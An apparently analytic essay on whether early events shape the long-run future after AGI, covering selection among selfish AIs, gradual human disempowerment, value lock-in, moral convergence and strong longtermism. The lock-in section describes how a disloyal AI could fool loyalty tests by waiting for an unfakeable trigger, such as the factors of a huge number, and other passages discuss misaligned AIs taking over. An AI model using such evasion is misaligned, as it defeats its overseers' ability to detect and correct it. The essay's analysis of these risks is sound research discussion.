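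But the calculation assumes that one kind of agent has the advantage however common it is. If the advantage goes to whichever kind is already more common, the starting shares decide the winner. Railway track gauges worked this way, because a gauge is more useful when more railways use it. Jedlička describes how Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute between rival gauges. The Union's victory in the American Civil War then helped the same gauge replace more than twenty others in the United States.

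Jedlička expects similar effects in AI from what he calls "foundational imprints", early choices about training data, rules and governance that leave lasting traces in later models. He cites reports that some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive requests, as one would expect from the country's regulations. These reports show that local rules affect present models, but not that the effects would survive fifty rounds of replacement. Still, selection preserves some of the past, since it works only if later systems resemble earlier ones. It removes traits that slow a system's spread, while a convention that doesn't slow it may last as long as the systems that carry it.

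### Whether selection favours selfishness

The premise about selfishness is harder to defend. Hendrycks himself uses web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology. Internet Explorer died out, despite Microsoft's efforts to impose it, because it was slow, insecure and failed to display many pages. Users chose the browsers that served them. Hendrycks replies, in effect, that a product can spread by being useful or merely by appearing useful. That is true, but which works better depends on how well customers and regulators can tell the difference. A country with good safety testing may get different AIs from one without it, so the outcome again depends on local conditions.

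Hendrycks also uses "selfish" broadly, to describe any agent whose behaviour helps it spread, often at others' expense, whether or not it intends harm. He says that an AI that puts a human out of work is often selfish in this sense. By that definition, it would be surprising if successful AIs weren't selfish. But an AI can replace a bookkeeper without being indifferent to whether bookkeepers live or die, and the catastrophic conclusion requires something much closer to that indifference.

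Another objection applies even if selection is strong. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that values might stop affecting which AIs succeed. If developers can easily give an AI any goal, and AIs with different goals are equally good at getting money, chips and security, then Lewontin's third condition fails for goals. An AI devoted to saving whales would build up power as effectively as one devoted to profit. This seems right while both are accumulating resources. Once the first AI starts spending on whales, it has less to reinvest than a rival whose only goal is to grow, and selection between them resumes. The objection is strongest if, by then, one side is so dominant that it no longer needs to compete.

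### Disempowerment without selfish machines

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) reaches a similarly bleak conclusion without assuming that any AI is selfish or seeks power. It starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they need people to function. Payments for labour make up about 60% of the US economy, and consumer spending about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police who will obey.

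AI could replace people in nearly all these roles. Institutions would then have less reason to look after people, and people would have fewer ways to make them do so. A strike, for example, achieves little if machines can do the strikers' jobs. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, whose governments are funded by oil or similar revenues and can give less attention to their citizens. Competition makes the process hard to stop, because those who resist "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". A company that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps human generals risks falling behind its rivals.

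Finally, they argue that the damage spreads, because companies that grow rich by replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, and so grow richer. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence events, and perhaps can't even feed themselves. No particular company or country has to start this process, so if the argument is right, it matters little who automates first.

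Even among oil states, the institutions a country already has when the money arrives evidently make a difference. Norway was a stable democracy when it discovered large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one. However, Norway still needs its citizens' work in a way that a fully automated state would not.

Jedlička objects more generally that Kulveit and colleagues treat technology as the force that drives history and people as onlookers, and that their feedback loops always make matters worse. In real societies, people notice what is happening to them and fight over it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s, and Hollywood writers struck in 2023, partly to demand rules on the use of AI.

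These cases show that people resist, but they are less helpful for judging whether resistance works. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and the power loom spread anyway. The writers had leverage because studios still needed them. Kulveit and colleagues expect automated surveillance and security forces to make future revolts easier to predict and suppress, which would remove a check that all past governments faced.

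His point about differences between countries is stronger. The European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and China's Communist Party tightly controls both companies and public debate, so he expects AI to take several paths rather than produce the single worldwide outcome in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Whether these paths stay separate depends on whether keeping people in charge makes a country poorer by a fixed percentage or slows its growth. If a country becomes 5% poorer than its rival but grows just as fast, it will still be 95% as rich in 5,000 years. If the two start equally rich but the country grows at 2% a year and its rival at 3%, it will be 61% as rich after 50 years and less than 1% as rich after 500. Even then, the poorer country may survive comfortably unless the rival uses its strength to take the poorer country's land or force it to change.

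### Can coordination stop the competition?

Hendrycks accepts that "unprecedented" global coordination could prevent competitive struggles and thwart natural selection. An agreement would need to remove the advantage of being ruthless, for example by making sure that any company caught using an unscrupulous AI lost more than it gained. It would not need to make every AI developer ethical.

Kulveit and colleagues see two obstacles. Companies that profit from automation will spend some of the profit on preventing such agreements, and using one institution to protect people from another can simply move the problem. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, people can meet their basic needs, but they rely on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment,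 though they don't claim that coordination is impossible.

Coordination is also hard to sustain over long periods. An agreement with a 0.5% chance of breaking down each year has a 78% chance of surviving for 50 years, but less than one chance in 70 billion of surviving for 5,000. An analyst looking that far ahead might conclude that coordination only postpones the result, as a low starting share did in the calculation about unscrupulous agents.

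An agreement can become more secure over time. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that a powerful group could make its arrangements last a few decades, then use that time to make them last for centuries. Countries that don't trust each other might jointly design AI systems to enforce their compromise, and give those systems the weapons to do it. If the annual chance of breakdown starts at 0.5% and halves every 50 years, the agreement has about a 61% chance of lasting forever.

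Competition might also end without an agreement. One coalition could win so thoroughly that nobody could challenge it, and its values would then face no competition, however inefficient they were. In either case selection stops, and local events still matter because the outcome depends on who made the agreement or won the contest, and on what they wanted at the time. The selection argument can therefore make local factors irrelevant only if nobody halts competition first, and that depends partly on local events.

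### Would careful reflection lead everyone to the same values?

Even if the winner keeps power permanently, who wins might not matter if every possible winner would eventually want the same things. This argument assumes that the people or AIs in power will reflect on their values, that reflection will bring different starting values close together, and that they will act on their conclusions. If all three assumptions hold, it makes little difference in the long run whether the first AGI belongs to the US government, the Chinese government or a company in San Francisco.

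In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to understand accurately what makes the future good and be significantly motivated to pursue it. They call this demanding form of convergence "WAM-convergence", for widespread, accurate and motivational, and they also ask how likely those conditions are. Accuracy matters a great deal to them because they want to know whether the future will be good, but it matters less to whether local events shape that future, since those events would be just as irrelevant if everyone converged on the same terrible mistake.

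In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) compares reaching an excellent future to sailing to an uninhabited island. If the island is large and close, a crew may land there without trying very hard. He and Moorhouse think it is small and that future people are unlikely to steer towards it. MacAskill expects a future in which humanity survives to be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. This is an expected value based on judgement, and someone who trusted reflection more, or thought that many kinds of future would be nearly ideal, would choose a much higher number.

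Past moral progress is weaker evidence than it looks that reflection leads people to the same values. Every government now outlaws slavery, but reflection may not be the only cause. Britain also used its navy against the slave trade, and its naval supremacy depended on local events. People can also agree now because their choices are limited. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only knowledge will both support schools and hospitals. But if each had a galaxy, the first might fill it with blissful beings that never learn anything, and the second with researchers that never enjoy themselves.

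Objective moral facts, if there are any, would make convergence more plausible, though people would still have to discover and care about them. MacAskill says his argument doesn't depend on such facts. Someone who rejects them can replace "the correct moral view" with the preferences he would have after ideal reflection. But then his neighbour's preferences after the same process might not match his.

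Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future* discusses the possibility that partial agreement might be enough for a good outcome if groups can bargain. For example, a group that wants to preserve the Earth's forests and a group that wants to settle distant galaxies can each get nearly everything they want. But the starting point still matters, because when two groups want the same galaxy, the one that starts with more power can usually demand more of it.

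The more serious problem is that institutions can choose not to reflect on their values. *AGI and Lock-in* allows that all "philosophically ambitious" institutions might eventually behave in much the same way, whatever values they began with. But an institution that feared this could forbid the kinds of thinking that might change its values, and stop progress in philosophy altogether. Convergence would then be possible only among institutions willing to risk such a change, and whether the first dominant institution is one of them could depend on who founded it.

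Convergence also wouldn't necessarily make the outcome predictable. The quintillionth decimal digit of pi is the same whoever calculates it, but nobody knows what it is. If all careful thinkers would agree after a thousand years of reflection, today's thinkers can know that the answer doesn't depend on local events without knowing what it is. To predict it, they would need to do at least some of the reflection.

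### Five answers to the question of what is settled

*AGI and Lock-in* opens with five claims about what will happen to intelligent life over millions or trillions of years:

- **A:** Humanity will almost certainly go extinct within a million years.
- **B:** Intelligent life will spread through the stars and, under Darwinian pressure, evolve rapidly towards whatever reproduces best.
- **C:** Moral reflection will reliably lead intelligent life to some particular higher goal, such as the happiness of all creatures.
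- **D:** The choices of intelligent life will never be predictable, even over the following thousand years.
- **E:** Many features of society could become stable for millions or trillions of years, but in many different forms, so early events decide which form lasts.

Under A, B and C, the outcome is more or less settled already. Under D it never will be, and under E it is open now but could be settled fairly soon. Hendrycks's argument supports something like B, though B claims much more than the argument does, and the arguments for moral convergence support C. The technological completion conjecture is compatible with all five. If it is true, the means to spread through the stars will exist, for example, but whether anyone will go and what they will do there remain open.

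The paper defends E, but mostly as a claim about what AGI would make possible. People might be able to build permanent institutions and choose not to, so the paper accepts that one could reasonably argue for A, B or C as the probable outcome. It describes D as unlikely.

The options on this list overlap and leave some gaps. If humanity died out and left AIs behind, A would be true, but B, C or E could still describe what the AIs do. An accident a million years from now might settle the outcome, which would be too late for E but would not leave the future permanently unpredictable, as D does. Different features of the future can also fall under different letters. For example, physics may already fix what technology can do, while who controls it remains open. MacAskill takes an intermediate view in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*. He estimates that this century will remove about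 a third of the expected variance in the future's value, which would make early events very important but leave most of the variance in place.

### Six questions at three horizons

The table below is the author's own analysis, and it counts years from the arrival of AGI. "Drops out" means that changing a local factor would barely change the answer. The row on capabilities rests on the safest assumptions, because it requires only that research continues and that nobody can hold back an important technology for ever. The row on the aims of AI systems requires much stronger assumptions. In the row on human survival, local factors still matter however long the horizon, because an accident in one company's laboratory would affect the answer just as much 5,000 years later.

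| Question | After 5 years | After 50 years | After 5,000 years | Assumption behind the 5,000-year answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can the most capable AI do? | Depends on the leading company, its chips and national rules | The leading company drops out, but a worldwide ban could still matter | Companies, countries and designs drop out | Research continues and the completion conjecture holds |
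| Which design do AI systems use? | Depends on which company's design wins | The company drops out, but its standards may survive | The winning design drops out, except perhaps for harmless conventions | Replacing a worse design always brings an advantage |
| Do people still do most paid work? | Depends on wages, unions and national law | The leading company drops out, but national law matters where a country can afford it | National law drops out | Competition never stops, and employing people slows growth |
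| Who controls most resources? | Depends on shareholders and governments | Company names mostly drop out, but the wealth they left behind may not | The first owners drop out | Nobody makes an early division of power permanent |
| What do the most powerful AIs aim at? | Depends on the developer's training methods and the law | The developer still matters if later systems copy its work | The developer and its country drop out | Selection or moral reflection replaces the original aims, and nobody stops it |
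| Are any humans alive? | Depends on safety work at a few companies and on governments | The same factors still matter | The same factors still matter | Extinction was neither almost certain nor almost impossible when AGI arrived |

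## How local events can have permanent effects

A laboratory accident that killed everyone would still matter after 5,000 years because nobody would be left to undo it. Most accidents don't have such lasting effects. If a flood destroys a town's only bridge, trade suffers until the town rebuilds, but a century later people may be exactly as well off as if the flood had never happened. An action's effects "wash out" when they fade like this, until the future is as it would have been without the action.

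### Washing out, path dependence and lock-in

Some effects of the flood are permanent. It may have delayed a wedding and so changed which children were born, and their descendants will be different people for as long as the family lasts. But nobody could have predicted whether those people would make the world better or worse. When people claim that effects "wash out", they usually mean that knowing whether the event happened doesn't help anyone estimate how good the distant future will be.

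An outcome is path dependent if it depends on which of several possible earlier events occurred. A standard example from probability theory is Pólya's urn, which starts with one red ball and one blue. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The share of red balls gradually settles, but before the first draw every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If the first ball is red, the chance that red ends up with a majority rises from 50% to 75%, while the hundredth draw makes almost no difference.

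Lock-in is a sharper form of path dependence. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define it in *AGI and Lock-in*. An important feature of humanity's long-term future is locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer possibilities have a non-trivial probability afterwards. The probabilities are those an imaginary observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours. Learning a fact that was already settled is therefore not a lock-in event, because the observer would already have known it.

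On this definition, a feature can be locked in without a ruler. If many independent groups set off for different parts of the galaxy and can never coordinate again, they have locked in a divided civilisation. The paper's main concern is global value lock-in, in which all powerful actors come to hold values from a much smaller range than was possible before, and are very unlikely ever to leave that range.

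The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier defined lock-in as a condition in which key aspects of the future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden et al. avoid that definition because it depends on who has which options. For example, a dictator who could free his subjects but never will has not made change impossible. Finnveden et al. acknowledge that their own definition fails to distinguish a rash decision to freeze society from the settled opinion of people who have thought for centuries and would still listen to a new argument.

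MacAskill adopts the definition of lock-in from Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, but says this makes lock-in just a large amount of predictable path dependence, with no clear boundary. To answer the claim that everything washes out, he looks for effects that might easily not have happened, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that change how good we should expect civilisation to be. The different children born after the flood meet the first two conditions but not the third.

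### How an institution could last for millions of years

Finnveden and his co-authors argue that AGI would make extreme lock-in feasible. If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, the institution could pursue almost any chosen values for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. It would have to keep an exact record of those values, have agents willing to carry them out, stop the agents from changing their minds, and survive disasters and enemies.

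Exact memory is the easiest part. The simplest digital error correction keeps several copies of the data and uses the majority value for each bit. Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of corruption in a year, independently of the others, and a computer compares the copies every year and repairs any that disagree. With three copies, the majority value for a bit has about a three in 10,000 chance of being wrong each year. With 31 copies of a trillion-bit file, the chance of losing even one bit in a million years is below three in a million. Modern codes achieve similar reliability with much less duplication. A meteorite that hit the building could still destroy all the copies together, so the institution would keep them in many places. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

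The file would have to contain more than a written constitution. We can't know what the Bible's writers would have thought about genetic engineering, because they didn't write down enough of their views. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests instead storing a whole mind that later officials could run and question, such as an emulation of a human brain or an AGI that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the institution's founders.

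Past rulers had to rely on people with ambitions of their own, and many lost power when the army or the secret police changed sides. If AGI can do any human job, an institution could give all its essential work to AI systems that share its goals. This requires solving the alignment problem, though an easier version than safety researchers usually try to solve. The systems need only be about as capable as humans, with values close enough to the founders' values. For example, an AI could differ from its makers about borderline cases and still stop every serious use of a banned weapon. The alignment methods can also be slow and expensive, because an institution that already dominates the world can forbid anyone to build faster, less trustworthy rival systems.

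### Checking for drift and fighting off rivals

Even perfectly stored values can change once a mind starts using them. Error correction ensures that a computer runs its program properly, but a learning system that runs properly still acquires new facts and habits, which may alter what it wants. Human values seem to be spread across many intuitions and patterns of thought, and an AGI's might be too.

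The main protection against drift is to consult a fresh copy of the original mind. When a difficult decision comes up, the institution starts this copy and tells it only what it needs to know. Since the way the facts are presented might sway the answer, the institution can start many copies, give each the evidence in a different order, and have them discuss the case. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

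AI systems that do long jobs can't restart every morning, so copies with less exposure to the work would supervise them and test their loyalty in simulated emergencies. A disloyal system could still pass these tests by waiting for a signal that testers cannot fake, such as the factors of an enormous number, which are very hard to find but easy to check. The institution could put the system under supervision whenever such a signal appeared, or try to read its intentions directly from its internal computations. Finnveden and his co-authors think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for this could eventually develop AGI transparent enough to inspect.

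Ord estimates that natural events have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. If that risk never changed, humanity would have only about a 37% chance of lasting a million years. An AI civilisation could therefore be expected to last millions of years only if machines were hardier than people. They probably would be, since germs can't infect them and nuclear power could keep them running through years of darkness after an asteroid strike. Eventually the ageing Sun would force the civilisation to leave the Earth.

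An institution that could make as many loyal AI agents as it liked would have less trouble with human enemies. *AGI and Lock-in* estimates that renting computing power roughly comparable to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, assigning one AI to watch one person day and night would cost about $88,000 a year. If computing became six times cheaper every decade, the slow end of the historical range, the cost would fall to about $2,400 a year after twenty years. The paper describes such close surveillance as feasible but probably unnecessary, because the institution mainly needs to stop people from building devastating weapons or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

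Finnveden and his co-authors call the arguments about storage and outside threats solid, but are less certain about alignment and drift, because they can't show they have found every source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since a society could achieve that by giving up growth and new technology altogether. They put the chance that stability is feasible for a trillion years at 20% or more, and above 50% if no aliens interfere. These judgments are only about what people could build, whether or not they will want to.

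The two most important assumptions, that alignment is solved and that one institution is dominant, also depend on each other. A dominant institution can take its time, which makes alignment easier, and armies of aligned AIs then keep it dominant. But someone has to become dominant first, perhaps in a race where they would lose the lead by being cautious. If they win with AIs that they wrongly believe to be loyal, those AIs may achieve lock-in instead. The paper acknowledges that failure at this step would be more likely to leave misaligned AIs in charge than to return the world to ordinary human politics.

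### Immortality, designed successors and ownership of the stars

MacAskill adds several ways early choices could last, some of which don't need a world government. One is immortality. He imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Even without copies, a ruler who never died would never have to hand power to a successor with different ideas.

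It is unclear how much death has limited tyrants. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom *AGI and Lock-in* cites, considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But the paper also reports Anders Sandberg's finding that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, apparently because most lose power in other ways first. Immortality would therefore add little to a ruler's time in power unless the ruler could also prevent being removed by coups, wars and elections.

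Designing our successors might do more to make the effects of local events permanent. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs whose preferences somebody has chosen, and thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator who had designed his citizens to adore him wouldn't need to spy on them. Democracies could have a milder version of the same problem. If moral progress depends on each generation growing up with slightly different views, parents who make sure their children agree with them will end it.

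People may also gain the power to edit their own minds. A believer might make his faith immune to evidence, or a party member might make her loyalty permanent to prove that it was sincere. Some edits would remove any motive to undo them, as when someone chooses to want to obey a certain teacher and to keep wanting to. One reader of MacAskill's argument objected that self-modification ought to make people change faster, and that those who can still adapt will outcompete those who can't. Self-modification could have both effects, and which one shaped the future would depend on whether people who had made themselves unable to change still had to compete.

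Space settlement could remove that need. If a star system is much easier to defend than to conquer, its first owner can keep it indefinitely. Any rule for dividing up the stars would then have lasting effects. "Finders keepers" would favour the group that was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour the richest. MacAskill thinks settlement could happen soon after an explosion in AI capabilities, because the Sun gives off enough energy in minutes or hours to launch small probes towards every star system in the Milky Way and the other galaxies within reach.

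A group doesn't need any of these technologies at the start. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", leaders who can hold on to power for 10 years use that time to secure another 20, then use the 20 to secure 40. If each stage carries a 10% risk of losing power, the regime has about a 17% chance of surviving 17 stages, which together last more than 1.3 million years. MacAskill wonders whether the American Founders have already done something like this. Their constitution has preserved recognisably liberal values for over two centuries, and if the United States were the first to develop superintelligence, AI systems might enforce those values from then on.

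Possibilities like these, rather than extinction or AI takeover, account for most of the one-third fall that MacAskill expects this century in the variance of the future's value. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread around their average. The first draw from Pólya's urn also reduces the variance of the final share of red balls by one-third. If that draw is red, the odds of a red majority rise from even to three to one, but every final share remains possible. A fall of this size is therefore much weaker than the phrase "lock-in" may suggest. MacAskill's figure is a personal judgement, not the result of a model.

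### Why the world might keep changing

MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* likens present society to molten glass, which people can still shape but which may soon set. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) identifies three contentious claims behind this picture: that society is fairly plastic now, that people can shape its future values, and that history tends to be plastic early and rigid later.

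The historical record gives little direct support for permanent effects. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years and the Aztec empire about a century. MacAskill replies that a long period of change can still end, as when a roulette wheel spins wildly until the ball drops into a slot. But we expect the ball to settle because we know about friction. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky (2021) looks for a similar reason to expect societies to stop changing. He lists the forces that have prevented rulers from keeping their societies unchanged, including death, the turnover of generations, natural disasters and limited control over what subjects do, and argues that advanced technology could nearly eliminate each of them.

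Examining each cause of collapse is better than extrapolating from past empires, but the list of causes has to be almost complete. Suppose regimes now last 200 years on average. If technology removed 99% of the yearly risk of collapse, they would last 20,000 years on average. To last a million, they would have to lose 99.98% of the risk, so a single overlooked cause responsible for one collapse in a thousand would keep them from lasting that long on average. Finnveden et al. say that their own list of past causes isn't meant to be exhaustive.

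The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would produce stable values. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he points out that firms, cities and nations can live indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal. Software also changes, and it rots as programmers modify it. This is good evidence that a mind's values won't stay the same merely because it doesn't die. It is weaker evidence against an institution that keeps restoring old copies, since no firm has ever been able to restore its founders. But a word processor from 1985 still runs exactly as it did, and hardly anyone uses it because everything around it has changed. An institution could likewise preserve its values perfectly and become less and less able to act on them, unless it also held back the rest of the world.

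Distance is a further difficulty, because the Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across and a colony on the far side could drift for a very long time before anyone at home heard about it. *AGI and Lock-in* answers that each expedition could carry a perfect copy of the values, along with agreed procedures for settling any differences if two branches meet again. Colonies would then need no outside correction, provided that each is stable by itself. If there are a billion colonies and each has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, about a thousand will drift. Those colonies would keep only their own systems if stars are easy to defend, but they may be enough to take over the rest of the galaxy if stars are easy to conquer and the colonies that drifted are aggressive.

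Hanson's dispute with Karnofsky is also about competition. On his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky wrote that whatever replaces humans as the main force in the world will create "highly stable civilizations" throughout the galaxy for billions of years. Hanson objected that continued competition between societies would keep the world changing. Karnofsky accepted that technology is less likely to abolish war than to abolish ageing, because a government in complete control of its own people can still be attacked from outside. But he thought competition might end if the first country to develop advanced AI gained the equivalent of several centuries' lead, if the great powers agreed to divide the galaxy between them, or if settlements proved easy to defend.

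He also noticed that endless competition needn't make the future unpredictable. Hanson himself expects the population to grow until nearly everyone has to work all the time to survive. If so, competition will fill the galaxy with hard-working, ambitious beings no matter who starts it, much as Hendrycks expects selection to favour selfish AIs. This is a good reply to someone who thinks the long run is unknowable, but accepting it means accepting part of Hanson's case, because this century's leaders can't choose the future if competition determines it.

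Hanson distinguishes this slow convergence through competition from a takeover by one immortal power with stable values. He finds only one route to such a takeover remotely adequate, "foom", in which a single AI improves itself so fast that it outclasses everyone else put together, and he is sceptical of that. He worries more about the measures MacAskill would like to see, which are a long period of safe reflection before humanity commits itself to anything and limits on how far one country can outgrow the others. Hanson thinks any authority strong enough to enforce these could also lock in its own values, and more quickly than competition would. MacAskill agrees that concentrated power is dangerous, partly because people who become dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic or narcissistic.

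### Extinction and whoever comes next

Extinction is permanent without anyone having to maintain it, whereas a regime lasts only while it keeps its values stable and its enemies weak. Many people who believe that other effects fade over time therefore make an exception for extinction. They conclude that anyone who cares about the distant future should concentrate on human survival, which is close to Bostrom's "maxipok" rule of maximising the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe.

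Contrary to the usual argument, MacAskill says that reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point raises the chance that there is any civilisation in our part of the universe by less than one percentage point, because somebody else might take our place. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would develop technology and rebuild civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. If no species did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle the region at around 50%.

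His estimate for aliens is in line with Hanson's model, though the model rests on indirect evidence, since nobody has seen any aliens. In posts collected under the title *Our Future*, Hanson estimates that expanding civilisations arise about once per million galaxies, spread at roughly half the speed of light, and would reach us in about a billion years. That delay would matter little to a civilisation that then lasted trillions of years.

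If both of MacAskill's chances are 50%, the region stays empty after human extinction only 25% of the time. He therefore suggests that preventing extinction might do about 75% less good for the distant future than a simple calculation implies. This assumes that the replacements would be as good as we are. If they would be only half as good, preventing extinction keeps about 62% of its value. If they would be more than a third better, our extinction would improve the distant future on average, although it would still be a calamity for the people it killed. These numbers come from guesses about creatures that may never exist, but they show that the case for preventing extinction also requires a judgment about how different civilisations compare, which its defenders hoped to avoid.

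AI takeover raises the same problem more directly. An AI that disempowered or killed everyone would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of its own, so a takeover would change who controls the future without leaving it empty. Anyone who calls this bad for the long run must believe that the AI's civilisation would be worse than ours. Most people do believe this, and MacAskill suspects that his readers will too. He then asks why they should feel able to compare humans with AIs but not, say, a world under permanent American leadership with one under permanent Chinese leadership. They could answer that human societies resemble each other much more than they resemble an AI's, but he replies that human futures might still differ enormously in value. Either way, someone who fears AI takeover for its long-run effects has already rejected the view that only extinction has effects worth predicting.

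### The dilemma between simplicity and influence

If local events have lasting effects, the long run is easier for people to influence but more complicated than it would be if those effects faded.

Information theory makes the conflict precise. An early event cannot provide more information about a final outcome, measured in bits, than there was uncertainty about that outcome beforehand. With two possible permanent endings at odds of two to one, early events can settle at most 0.92 bits, and with only one possible ending they can settle nothing. A thousand equally likely endings would leave far more to settle, but such a future would not be simple. The uncertainty has to be real in the sense that Finnveden and his co-authors intend, unlike uncertainty about a distant digit of pi, which nobody can influence.

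Having both is most plausible if the future has very few possible endings and they differ hugely in value. There can be just two, such as someone being alive or no one being alive. Karnofsky describes three: governments freeze their societies, competition fills the galaxy with strivers, or people deliberately keep the future open. He thinks this century might determine which one happens. If it did, he thinks it would have been extraordinarily important, even if the future stayed open and later generations made all the interesting choices.

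A short list of endings makes it easier to say what is at stake, but not what to do. To make human survival more likely, someone has to know which laboratory is careless, which government would sign a treaty and whether its successor would keep to it. A longer horizon doesn't remove these questions, which come from the five-year version of the analysis. It also won't always be clear when they stop mattering. If MacAskill is right about escape velocity, a regime could pass the point of no return while it still looked likely to last only ten more years.

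## The argument that long-run effects should come first

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions today. This goes further than saying that a choice made this year may still matter in a million years, which someone could accept while thinking that this year's famine matters more. Their argument has three premises: far more people may live in the future than live now, their interests count as much as ours, and some of the things we can do now would change their prospects. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley express the second premise as the claim that how much an event matters doesn't depend on when it happens.

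Many people hold a weaker view. In *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection that includes a version of the 2021 paper, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) define longtermism as roughly the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, but not necessarily the only one. Toby Ord wrote in a 2024 comment on *Is the Far Future Irrelevant for Moral Decision-Making?* that he doesn't endorse strong longtermism.

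Strong longtermism also covers fewer decisions than its name suggests. Greaves and MacAskill apply it to "the most important decision situations facing agents today", which are choosing a career and deciding how to spend money that could go to any cause. In those situations, they claim, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, which they take to start about 100 years after the decision, and does much more good there than in the near future. The claim doesn't cover ordinary decisions such as where a mayor should run bus routes. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) point out that the standard arguments concern a few risks and a few kinds of choice, whereas many longtermists are attracted to a view that covers nearly every choice.

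Greaves and MacAskill claim that far-future effects do most to determine how good our options are, and that these effects also do most to determine what we ought to do. The second claim, about duty, needs its own argument, because someone might agree that giving a kidney to a stranger is the best thing she could do this year without agreeing that she has to do it.

### What $100 can buy

For comparison, Greaves and MacAskill use bed nets that protect against malaria. Distributing the nets saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the good that money can do in the near future, leaving out the nets' long-run effects. They think nets are unlikely to also be the best way to help the far future, since it would be a suspicious coincidence if one purchase were best for both.

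"The Case for Strong Longtermism" uses three estimates of the expected number of future people. The lowest, 10^14 (100 trillion), assumes that ten billion people live in each century for a million years and that nobody ever settles space or creates conscious machines. The middle estimate is 10^18 and the main one is 10^24. The estimates differ so much because unlikely but enormous futures dominate an expected value. Starting from the lowest estimate, a 50% chance of no future people only halves the expected number, while a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years makes it about a hundred times larger.

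Their estimate for AI has two more inputs. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as human extinction at 0.1% over the coming century, which they call highly conservative because surveys of experts tended to give 1% to 10%. They also assume that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of these catastrophes. Multiplying the two shows that $1 billion would reduce the risk by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. A billion dollars is ten million lots of $100, so each $100 reduces the risk by one in a trillion. If 100 trillion people are still to come, each $100 saves 100 lives in expectation.

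They make similar calculations for finding the remaining large asteroids and for strengthening health systems against pandemics. The table gives the equivalent number of lives saved per $100.

| Use of $100 | If 10^14 people are expected | If 10^18 | If 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Detecting asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preventing pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
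| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

On the lowest estimate, only AI safety beats bednets, and it has the least evidence behind it. Astronomers can count asteroids and work out how often they hit the Earth, but Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence about what AI safety work achieves. A reader who distrusts their AI figures can therefore accept the argument only by assuming a much larger future, with people living throughout the solar system or minds running on computers.

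A reader who accepts the AI figures, however, hardly needs to assume a large future population. If $100 reduces the risk by one in a trillion, AI safety matches bednets once 25 billion people are still to come, which is about 250 years of births at ten billion a century. Most of the disagreement about the AI case should therefore be about the two inputs. If both were 0.001%, $100 would save only 0.001 lives on the lowest population estimate, and bednets would save far more. Greaves and MacAskill call that combination unreasonable but accept that this is contentious.

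The inputs also depend on how much other people spend. When they wrote, the only major foundation focused on these risks spent less than $30 million a year on them. They call this neglect crucial to their argument and say they aren't sure strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the most valuable long-term projects.

Someone who thinks that nothing we can do today would help the far future could still pay for research into what might, or save the money until a good opportunity appears. Greaves and MacAskill mention that Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, to pay out over 200 years. By 1990, Boston's share had grown to almost $5 million and Philadelphia's to $2.3 million. They conclude that the sceptic has to believe both that every present option is useless and that no useful one will turn up later. This is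 a fair point, but a fund that waits for a good opportunity helps the far future only if its trustees recognise one.

### Discounting future lives

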